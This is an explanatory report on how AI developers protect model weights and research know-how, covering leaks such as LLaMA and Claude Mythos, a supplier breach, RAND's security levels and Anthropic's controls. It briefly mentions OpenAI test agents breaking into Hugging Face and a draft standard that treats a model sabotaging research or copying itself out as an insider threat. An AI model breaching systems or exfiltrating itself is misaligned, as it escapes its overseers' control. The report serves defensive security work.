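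But a theft can give away the lead that the company moved fast to gain. Suppose security controls delay a company by *D* days a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft by *q*, and a theft would save a rival *L* days of work. On this simple accounting, the controls are worth having when *qL* is greater than *D*. If a theft would save the rival 180 days and the controls cut its chance by ten percentage points, the controls are worth a delay of up to 18 days a year. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of *q*. However, *L* is larger for a company that is far ahead, so the leaders have the most reason to accept delay.

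This accounting also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic or Google if it releases a model a month late, whereas much of the harm from a leak to a hostile government would fall on other people. DePue may well be right about how companies behave, but that is a reason to impose the same security requirements on all of them rather than accept weak security.

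A company can also put the few methods that give it an advantage into separate, restricted repositories and leave ordinary code open, which is roughly what OpenAI says it does. Deciding what to restrict is difficult because an experiment may look routine until it works, and by then many people have seen it.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI made most of its changes after its own test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a large share for a company whose employees had accused it of putting speed first, though the reassignment may not last.

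AI systems now sort almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before human analysts see them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI's models also search the company's systems for weaknesses, including excessive permissions. This search may be the most useful of the changes for reducing insider risk, because it could find access that employees no longer need. However, OpenAI would still have to remove the excessive permissions, and a model can't easily identify a permission as excessive if the company has decided to let all its engineers read the monorepo.

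OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has also cut its frontier training systems off from the live internet and begun monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. OpenAI designed these measures to contain its models, but cutting off the internet also makes it harder for an employee to send weights out of a cluster. The company acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow model releases, so it has accepted some of the delay that DePue thought competition ruled out, though it did so after a public failure and mainly to control its models.

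On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment on the staff's warnings, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint" with the start-up Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Days earlier, Cathedral had said that it hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Hale (2026) reports in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

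Such tests are good at finding flaws like the one Hacktron used, but less suited to catching an employee who misuses access the company gave him. OpenAI has an insider-risk team, and even before the arrest it trained staff to wipe whiteboards, keep the company's logo off their clothes outside the office and be wary of strangers who befriend them at playgrounds. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do, so they miss threats that develop later. He has a product to sell, but his description fits Ding's case at Google.

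## Access passed on by partners: LLaMA, Mistral and Claude Mythos

Ding and Alfozan were employees, and their companies could question them, film them in the office and search their work accounts. AI developers also give access to researchers, early customers and contractors, but have much less control over them. In three cases between 2023 and 2026, this kind of access spread to people the developer had never approved. Meta and Mistral had each handed over a file of weights, while Anthropic had given out only a connection to its model and so had far more ways to respond.

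### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that researchers, government officials and members of civil society could apply for access. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and those it approved could download the weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which can be stored on a laptop.

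Meta had a reason to share LLaMA's weights with researchers, who need them to retrain the model or examine its inner workings. Remote access would only have let them see the model's answers.

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted a link to download LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file can also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta did not need any monitoring to notice the leak, since someone even submitted a request on its own GitHub page to add the link there. Vice called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

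Meta had relied on every recipient keeping the file private. If each of *N* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 1,000 recipients and a 0.5% chance each, a leak is about 99% likely. Better vetting that cut each person's chance to 0.1% would still leave the probability at about 63%, as would sending the file to only 200 people. These figures are illustrative, but a developer knows how many people it sent the file to and can't be sure that better vetting made each of them five times less likely to leak it.

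In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread, given how few protections it had. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting them connect to the model or work with it on Meta's own computers. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. Meta may therefore not have minded the leak much. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The LLaMA leak is therefore a poor guide to how well a company could guard a model it strongly wanted to keep to itself.

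The senators worried mainly about misuse. They noted that LLaMA would write a message to a parent pretending to be their son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. By contrast, *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, argued that earlier open models had done far more good than harm and that wide access to LLaMA would help research.

### Mistral's early customers

In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan without a named developer. According to The Decoder, people who tried it found that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had published, in most tests. VentureBeat reports that some suspected Mistral had released it covertly as a stunt, while others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

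Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model (post reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning each weight had been rounded to take up less memory, and carried a watermark.

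This is the company's account, and no court has tested it. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee, and he did not suggest that anyone had paid for the file. He played down its importance, saying that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". That may be fair, since Mistral had already moved on to better models. But strangers could now run, for free, a model that rivalled the best one Mistral had published, and Mistral could not stop them.

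### What watermarks and agreements achieve

A developer can mark each recipient's copy with a different set of small changes to the weights and record who received which. If a copy turns up online, the developer can check its marks against that record. Rounding the weights or training the model further may obscure the marks, and two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ. A match identifies whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, since the recipient may be a company with hundreds of staff or may have had the copy stolen.

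Mensch mentioned the watermark in his post, which suggests that it helped Mistral recognise its model and perhaps identify the customer, but he did not say so. In LLaMA's case, Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier, meant for tracing leaks, in the files. Days later the download was still available and Meta had taken no visible action. A mark is probably most useful before a leak, when it can make recipients careful, but this depends on their expecting the developer to act on it.

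Access agreements have a similar weakness. A developer can sue a recipient who breaks one, or refuse them the next model, but someone who downloads the file from 4chan hasn't signed an agreement. The developer may still have a copyright claim and can ask websites to remove copies, though this does little to stop sharing over BitTorrent. *Runaway LLaMA* described the result as ironic, because conscientious researchers would obey Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked model. Stanford researchers who had made a variant of LLaMA called Alpaca held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, even though anonymous users already had the original model.

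### Why neither leak counts as a theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, which is consistent with both leaks. Meta and Mistral had sent the files out themselves, so nobody had to break into their storage or exceed a permission to get a copy. The breach occurred when a recipient apparently passed the file on. This is leakage by an insider, as defined earlier, because the recipient had legitimate access and misused it.

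The distinction is useful for defence, because a cap on outgoing data does not protect a file that the company sends on purpose. It matters less to someone who mainly wants to know whether strangers can obtain models that developers meant to restrict. Strangers have done so at least twice, and a count of confirmed thefts leaves out both cases.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in testing the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft,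 and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity agency CISA was not among them. The partners could query the model but did not receive its weights.

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined that person's credentials with information about Anthropic that had leaked from another company. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration,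 and also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group said it was curious about new models and reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. It is unclear from public accounts whether the contractor's employee lent the credentials knowingly or was careless with them.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had detected no breach beyond those systems and no compromise of its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It does not appear to have published any findings since. The public account of the incident therefore relies on a detailed press report and a cautious company statement. No one is known to have been charged.

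Anthropic made its statement only after Bloomberg's questions, and the group still had access when the story appeared. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams said that if Mythos were as dangerous as the marketing implied, the lack of first-rate detection would be "wildly irresponsible". Anthropic has not said when it first noticed the group, so he may be wrong about what it knew. But if it knew, it is hard to see why it would have left the group connected for two weeks. Detection was difficult because a contractor's staff are supposed to try out unreleased models, and a request for a simple website looks like a test. But Anthropic could have checked whether an account was being used by more people, or from more locations, than the contractor had assigned to the work.

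*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought the leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic for LLaMA supports his argument in general, but the weak point here was a contractor that tested Anthropic's models, so a shorter list of partners would not have helped. Lindner also guessed, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had.

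### Losing a file and losing a connection

Someone who has the weights file can run the model without the developer. With remote access, every request has to go to computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company working with it, so the developer can cancel the credential, close the route or tighten the filters from the next request on.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) gives the date as 12 June. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the shutdown took only hours and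 that some American Glasswing partners kept their preview access. Meta could not have obeyed such an order for LLaMA after 3 March 2023.

The same power can also harm honest users, because a company that depends on access to a model can lose it through a decision it had no part in. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so everyone lost access to the models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good defensive tools away from the people who needed them.

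Cutting off access also doesn't take back the answers people already have. If the Discord group had asked Mythos for ways to break into a bank's software, the group would still have them after losing access. A group with enough answers could use them to train another model, as in the distillation described earlier. The damage therefore depends on how much people extract before someone notices, and two weeks is long enough to extract a lot from a model that can find flaws overnight.

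Partners who connect to a model don't receive its weights, but the weights still have to be protected where they are stored. Anthropic relies on second approvals, limits on outgoing data and encrypted computing to protect them there.

### Mercor, a supplier to several rivals

The leaked information that helped the Discord group came from Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the Mythos incident to the breach at Mercor, but this overstates the connection, because the group also needed the contractor's credentials.

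The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Attackers used its maintainers' stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so that was long enough to reach many computers. The malicious code collected credentials from the computers that installed it. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, and described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. The attack resembles the one on TanStack that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May.

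The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages. Mercor has not confirmed how much the attackers took. At least seven class actions accuse it of mishandling contractors' data, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), which lists biometrics and computer screenshots among the exposed material.

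The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains that the AI companies' larger concern was their training methods. A developer that orders thousands of graded answers from doctors reveals what it is trying to improve, and its instructions to the doctors reveal what it counts as a good answer. Ding took this kind of know-how from Google. An attacker would normally have to break into Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta separately to get it. Mercor worked for all three, so one break-in could expose something about each of them, however well they had divided up their own files. A supplier can reduce this danger by keeping each customer's material under separate credentials, and a customer can reduce it by sending only what the task requires.

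The same attack hit thousands of companies, so Mercor was partly unlucky. It may also have been negligent, since a three-year-old company growing that fast could easily have collected sensitive material faster than it learned to protect it, but nobody has published evidence either way.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its data. By July, Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect the breach to do Mercor lasting harm, so the pressure for better security comes mainly from its customers.

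## RAND's security levels and the standard built on them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels that a customer could use to specify how much security it wants from a supplier, or a government from an AI company. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. Sella Nevo and five co-authors drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They considered only the theft of weights, not sabotage or the theft of know-how, so the scale does not cover the files Ding copied from Google.

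### From attackers to levels

Nevo and his co-authors divided attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing credentials. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks; physical break-ins; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors against real targets.

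Employees are easier to recruit than many people assume because recruiters can hide who they are. A foreign intelligence service can pose as a company that pays engineers to try a new product, or as a campaign for openness if an employee thinks AI companies are too secretive. An employee who agrees may never realise that they are helping a thief, and one who refuses and reports the approach may not know who was behind it.

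The next step was to ask experts how likely an operation of each grade was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). For the vector "bribes and cooperation", RAND gives these scores:

| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Score | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | Up to 20% |
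| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 4 | 60–80% |
| States' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 | 60–80% |
| States' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 | Over 80% |

The third grade also includes insiders acting for themselves, who have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already have access.

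These scores are expert judgements; nobody has measured how often attempts to bribe AI company staff succeed. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and their views on human intelligence varied widely. The scores are for an average technology company with only basic protection, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A score of 4 for bribery by a crime syndicate therefore means that experts thought a capable syndicate could probably find someone useful to bribe at a poorly defended company, not that it has a 60–80% chance of stealing a model that way.

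The scores largely determine where each defence belongs on the scale, because defences against a vector start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Crime syndicates are the first attackers to score above 1 for bribery, so defences against it start at SL3. For candidate placement, in which a state trains an agent and gets them hired, crime syndicates score 1 but standard state operations score 3, so defences start at SL4.

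### An insider at each level

SL3 is the first level designed to stop a lone insider, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher who wants to sell a model. RAND acknowledges that SL2 does not cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL4 addresses insiders working for a state in routine operations, and SL5 addresses those involved in a leading state's few highest-priority operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

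| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | Relevant groups of staff | Relevant staff, including the full development team | 100 with capped output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to copy | No outside parties under any circumstances | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Copies of the weights | Mainly at a cloud provider | On servers only, possibly in many places | In a few central locations | On physically separate machines | On a network with no outside connection, or inside sealed hardware |
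| Approvals | None listed | None listed | Two people for sensitive code; several, including an executive, for a full copy | 24-hour wait before code changes take effect | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |
| Monitoring | Log of who opened the weights | Log that nobody can edit | Human spot checks and automatic alerts | Alert on any unfamiliar behaviour; hardware protects the logs | As SL4 |
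| Vetting | None listed | None listed | Background checks for all; screening every six months for people with access | Integrity tests; a reliability programme like the US military's for nuclear weapons staff | Adds bodyguards and counterintelligence support |
| Physical isolation | Cloud provider's guards | Guarded data centre, logged visitors | Hourly patrols, monthly searches for hidden devices | No phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, weekly equipment inspections |

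The biggest change for an ordinary engineer comes at SL3. At SL2, she can still copy the weights to another company server for a test, as long as the copy has the same protection as the original. At SL3, nobody can read the weights directly during normal work. Staff use them through software that returns only limited output, or they work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND admits that many existing workflows break this rule, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internals.

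The experts disagreed about how many people need access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 are a compromise, and RAND does not present them as calculated.

Per-person limits on data leaving a system slow a group of insiders less than a lone one. RAND suggests that at SL3 each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte of results a month, with perhaps 50 researchers approved. It also warns that a thief can round each weight to four bits and still have a decent model, which would shrink a trillion-weight model to about 500 gigabytes. A lone researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need more than 40 years to take it, but all 50 together would need ten months. At SL4, one cap applies to all connections combined, at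 perhaps 5% of the weights' full size per year. The same theft would then take about five years, however many people took part.

A state can recruit two employees who approve each other's requests, or break into both their computers. RAND therefore recommends that at SL4 even two people working together should need further approval to reach the machines. The 24-hour wait gives other staff time to notice a change that two compromised accounts proposed and approved overnight. RAND also recommends that companies at SL4 vet their investors, who could press management to give a partner access. SL5 includes bodyguards because a state may threaten people it can't bribe.

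The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had, for illustration, a 30% chance of getting through each layer, 9% of attempts would get through two layers, 0.8% through four, and fewer than one in ten thousand through eight. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. An insider may have legitimate access through several layers at once, so extra layers help less against an administrator than against an outsider.

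SL3 requires companies to check that any supplier with access to sensitive material is as secure as they are, a rule that would have covered Mercor. The monthly search for hidden devices is less relevant to the recorder at OpenAI. RAND lists the search among the protections for the weights, so it need not include a conference room, and OpenAI found the recorder within about two days anyway.

RAND also recommends training staff to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report that found that in almost 40% of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, someone had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. The intern who scanned Ding's badge knew that he was not in the office, but colleagues scanned badges for each other so often that she may not have thought it worth reporting.

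### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology and expected companies to need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a March draft updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten families. The standard adapts a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, published by the US standards agency NIST.

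The voluntary draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff because these take years to arrange. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it and want a company that has prepared this way to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. They thank security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing but note that this does not imply endorsement.

Under the draft, a company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to the most important models and the systems that protect them. All staff fill in a private version of the US government's security-clearance questionnaire. At the third level, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. At the fourth, they must give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions that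 continue after they leave the company. At least one custodian must take part whenever an operation on the weights needs two people's approval.

These reporting rules fit the allegations against Alfozan, whose contacts in Saudi Arabia and planned move there are central to the case. But Ding evaded a similar rule at Google by saying nothing. The draft requires custodians to be rescreened only every 13 months, whereas RAND suggests every six months for anyone with access at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues rely more on continuous monitoring between checks, which may well be better at catching someone whose loyalties change after hiring.

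The building requirements come from US government rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices are forbidden inside. Only custodians may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Every office connected to the protected network must meet the same rules, including one in central San Francisco.

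Machines that hold the weights also need shielded cabinets, because a skilled eavesdropper can recover information from the machines' radio emissions. The cabinets must weaken those emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough shielding outside classified settings. A company that builds an ordinary data centre now may therefore be unable to upgrade it to SL5 later.

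The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Each protected area for weights within that network must fit inside a single building, and staff must carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the Task Force lists as an open problem.

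A company that makes its money answering millions of customer requests over the internet could hardly work like this. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more doing research internally than serving customers. The draft also treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat, although it has no measures specifically for that yet.

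Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some problems remain unsolved. They doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to stop a leading intelligence service, because it may use only records it can lawfully access, and they suggest that governments may have to help. The chips are not ready either, since commercial confidential computing doesn't protect against physical tampering. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, lists working prototypes and joint research with government agencies among the taskforce's plans. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

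### Know-how needs its own scale

RAND's first set of security levels, which covers model weights, relies on the weights being very large and kept in a few places. Know-how is compact, and copies of it exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A company that fully met the levels could therefore still lose its best ideas, for example through conversation at a conference dinner.

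*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second RAND scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It identified 44 attack vectors and set five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker. Participants in the study rated threats from human intelligence and from the defenders' own weaknesses as highly feasible for every grade, including amateurs, whereas the 2024 report gave amateurs the lowest score for bribery. The difference makes sense because an attacker may be able to get an idea just by asking an engineer about her work.

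About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At this rate, stolen methods that let a rival train the same model with a quarter of the computing power would give it about 16 months of the field's ordinary progress.

The main defence on the second scale is compartmentation, which becomes stricter from ISL2 upwards so that fewer people know the whole of a method. OpenAI does the opposite by letting many engineers read one large code repository, although it says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly involve ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal document classification, an insider-threat programme and separate networks, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a normal company could manage all three.

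ISL4 and ISL5 may restrict where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to. These restrictions would affect many more employees than the equivalent rules for weights, because a company can limit permission to copy a model to 20 people but needs many more to work out how to train one. Researchers who value open discussion might leave, taking what they know with them.

A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how, which could make sense if the company thinks its weights are the more likely target. But someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, so protecting know-how well also requires adequate protection for the weights.

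### How developers measure up

The assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Much of the reaction concerned Chinese hackers, but a company at SL3 should also be able to stop one of its own engineers. A company just below SL3 may not be able to do that reliably, or it may have missed the level for another reason, such as slow software updates. It is unclear from the newspaper's account which applies.

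Outsiders can examine companies' written commitments more easily than their actual defences. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, credits Anthropic with clearly defining which attackers its ASL-3 security standard does and does not cover. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, and the company applied it to its latest model at the time. The review also describes the measures Anthropic promises as high-level outcomes. A promise of "ongoing and effective monitoring", for instance, is much harder to check than a limit of 20 people who can copy the weights.

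Outside reviewers scored AI developers' safety frameworks against a common list of criteria, and the median developer scored 18%. A company that matched the highest score any developer had earned on each criterion would have scored 51%. These scores cover risk management in general, not just security, and a company may do more than it promises in public. But they suggest that most developers could improve considerably just by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made.

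### Can anyone stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could significantly obstruct a leading state's top-priority operations. There is good evidence for this view. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, despite their heavy investment in security. The main defence at SL5 is a network with no outside connection, and RAND estimates that a top-priority operation has a 60–80% chance of getting into one. An employee whose family is under threat may also help a thief, however strong the building's physical security is.

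Going beyond SL2 is still worthwhile, because most thieves are not leading states with years to spend. SL3 should stop a disgruntled engineer or a criminal gang. Even states have to choose their targets. RAND estimates that the most capable can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, which may cost a hundred times as much. A top-priority operation would probably get into a disconnected network, but a standard one would have only a 20–40% chance. A company that reaches SL4 therefore forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations or choose another target.

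This argument is weaker for the company with the best model, since a state might use its best team to steal those weights. RAND points out that the budgets also overstate the cost of one more theft, because states reuse tools and networks they have already built. The company still benefits if a theft takes three years instead of three weeks, because it has more chances to detect the attempt and the model is older by the time it is stolen.

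Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the Task Force's director, says the group aims to raise the probability that AI companies are protected by 2028, partly to buy time for research on keeping AI systems under control. This aim is more defensible than perfect security, but the time is limited. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, shows that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If algorithms improved at the threefold yearly rate of 2012 to 2023 and nothing else changed, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $110 million two years later. By then a state might build its own version instead of stealing one, and so might many groups that could not have afforded the original.

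## Anthropic's controls on its weights: second approvals, egress limits and encrypted computing

Anthropic has published enough about how it protects its weights for outsiders to compare its measures with RAND's levels. The central document dates from May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, such as biological weapons, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters that block requests for such help.

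Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new security controls. Company laptops run only approved programs, changes to security code need extra reviewers, and decoys help expose intruders. Two controls, two-person authorization and an egress limit, deal directly with copying the weights. Under its own standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

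### Which insiders Anthropic promised to stop

Under ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The commitment covered attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as untargeted hacking by states. It excluded attacks by states that single out Anthropic and by about ten other groups with similar capabilities. It also covered theft by "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not by "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it temporarily.

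The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. The engineer in the earlier example, who needs a copy of the weights to test a change, would count as sophisticated on her first day, while a trained spy in the sales department would count as basic.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, by amending a footnote in its policy. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, which is hard to accept because the policy no longer covered a lone engineer who wanted to sell a model. The timing also makes it look as if the company fitted the standard to the controls it had ready, though Anthropic has not given that as its reason.

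Anthropic said it left out the most capable attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That reasoning holds for a state with its own weapons scientists, but it is weaker for an employee, who could pass the weights to one of the criminal or terrorist groups that the promise does cover.

Critics also asked who outside Anthropic counts as an insider, since cloud companies run many of the computers that hold its models. One argued online that hundreds of people at these companies, or at least tens, might have both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, and that few readers would realise the footnote excluded them. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the promise did cover partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic would still treat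 a theft by an excluded insider as a security incident. The staff member was giving a personal impression and did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners, and the critic was not persuaded. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks all leading developers should do. It recommends that once models can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, would get little help from it in causing a catastrophe. By then, the developer's weights should also be protected to roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself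 promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, log all critical development work and have AI search those logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

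Even after the rewrite, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic says there that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such insiders or the most capable states. ASL-3 is therefore weaker against employees than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is designed to stop a lone insider.

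### How a second approval works

Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier model security* described two-party control as under way. Under this system, engineers have no permanent access to the weights and must request it each time. They prove their identity with a physical security key and give a written reason for the request, which a second person approves or refuses. Approved access lasts for a limited period and ends automatically.

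Requiring a second person to approve each temporary session stops a thief who has stolen only one employee's credential. It also gives the security team far fewer hours of access to monitor. Suppose 40 engineers work with the weights. If they all have permanent access, the team has to monitor 6,720 person-hours a week. If each engineer instead opens two four-hour sessions a week, the total falls to 320, and any copying outside those sessions is suspicious in itself.

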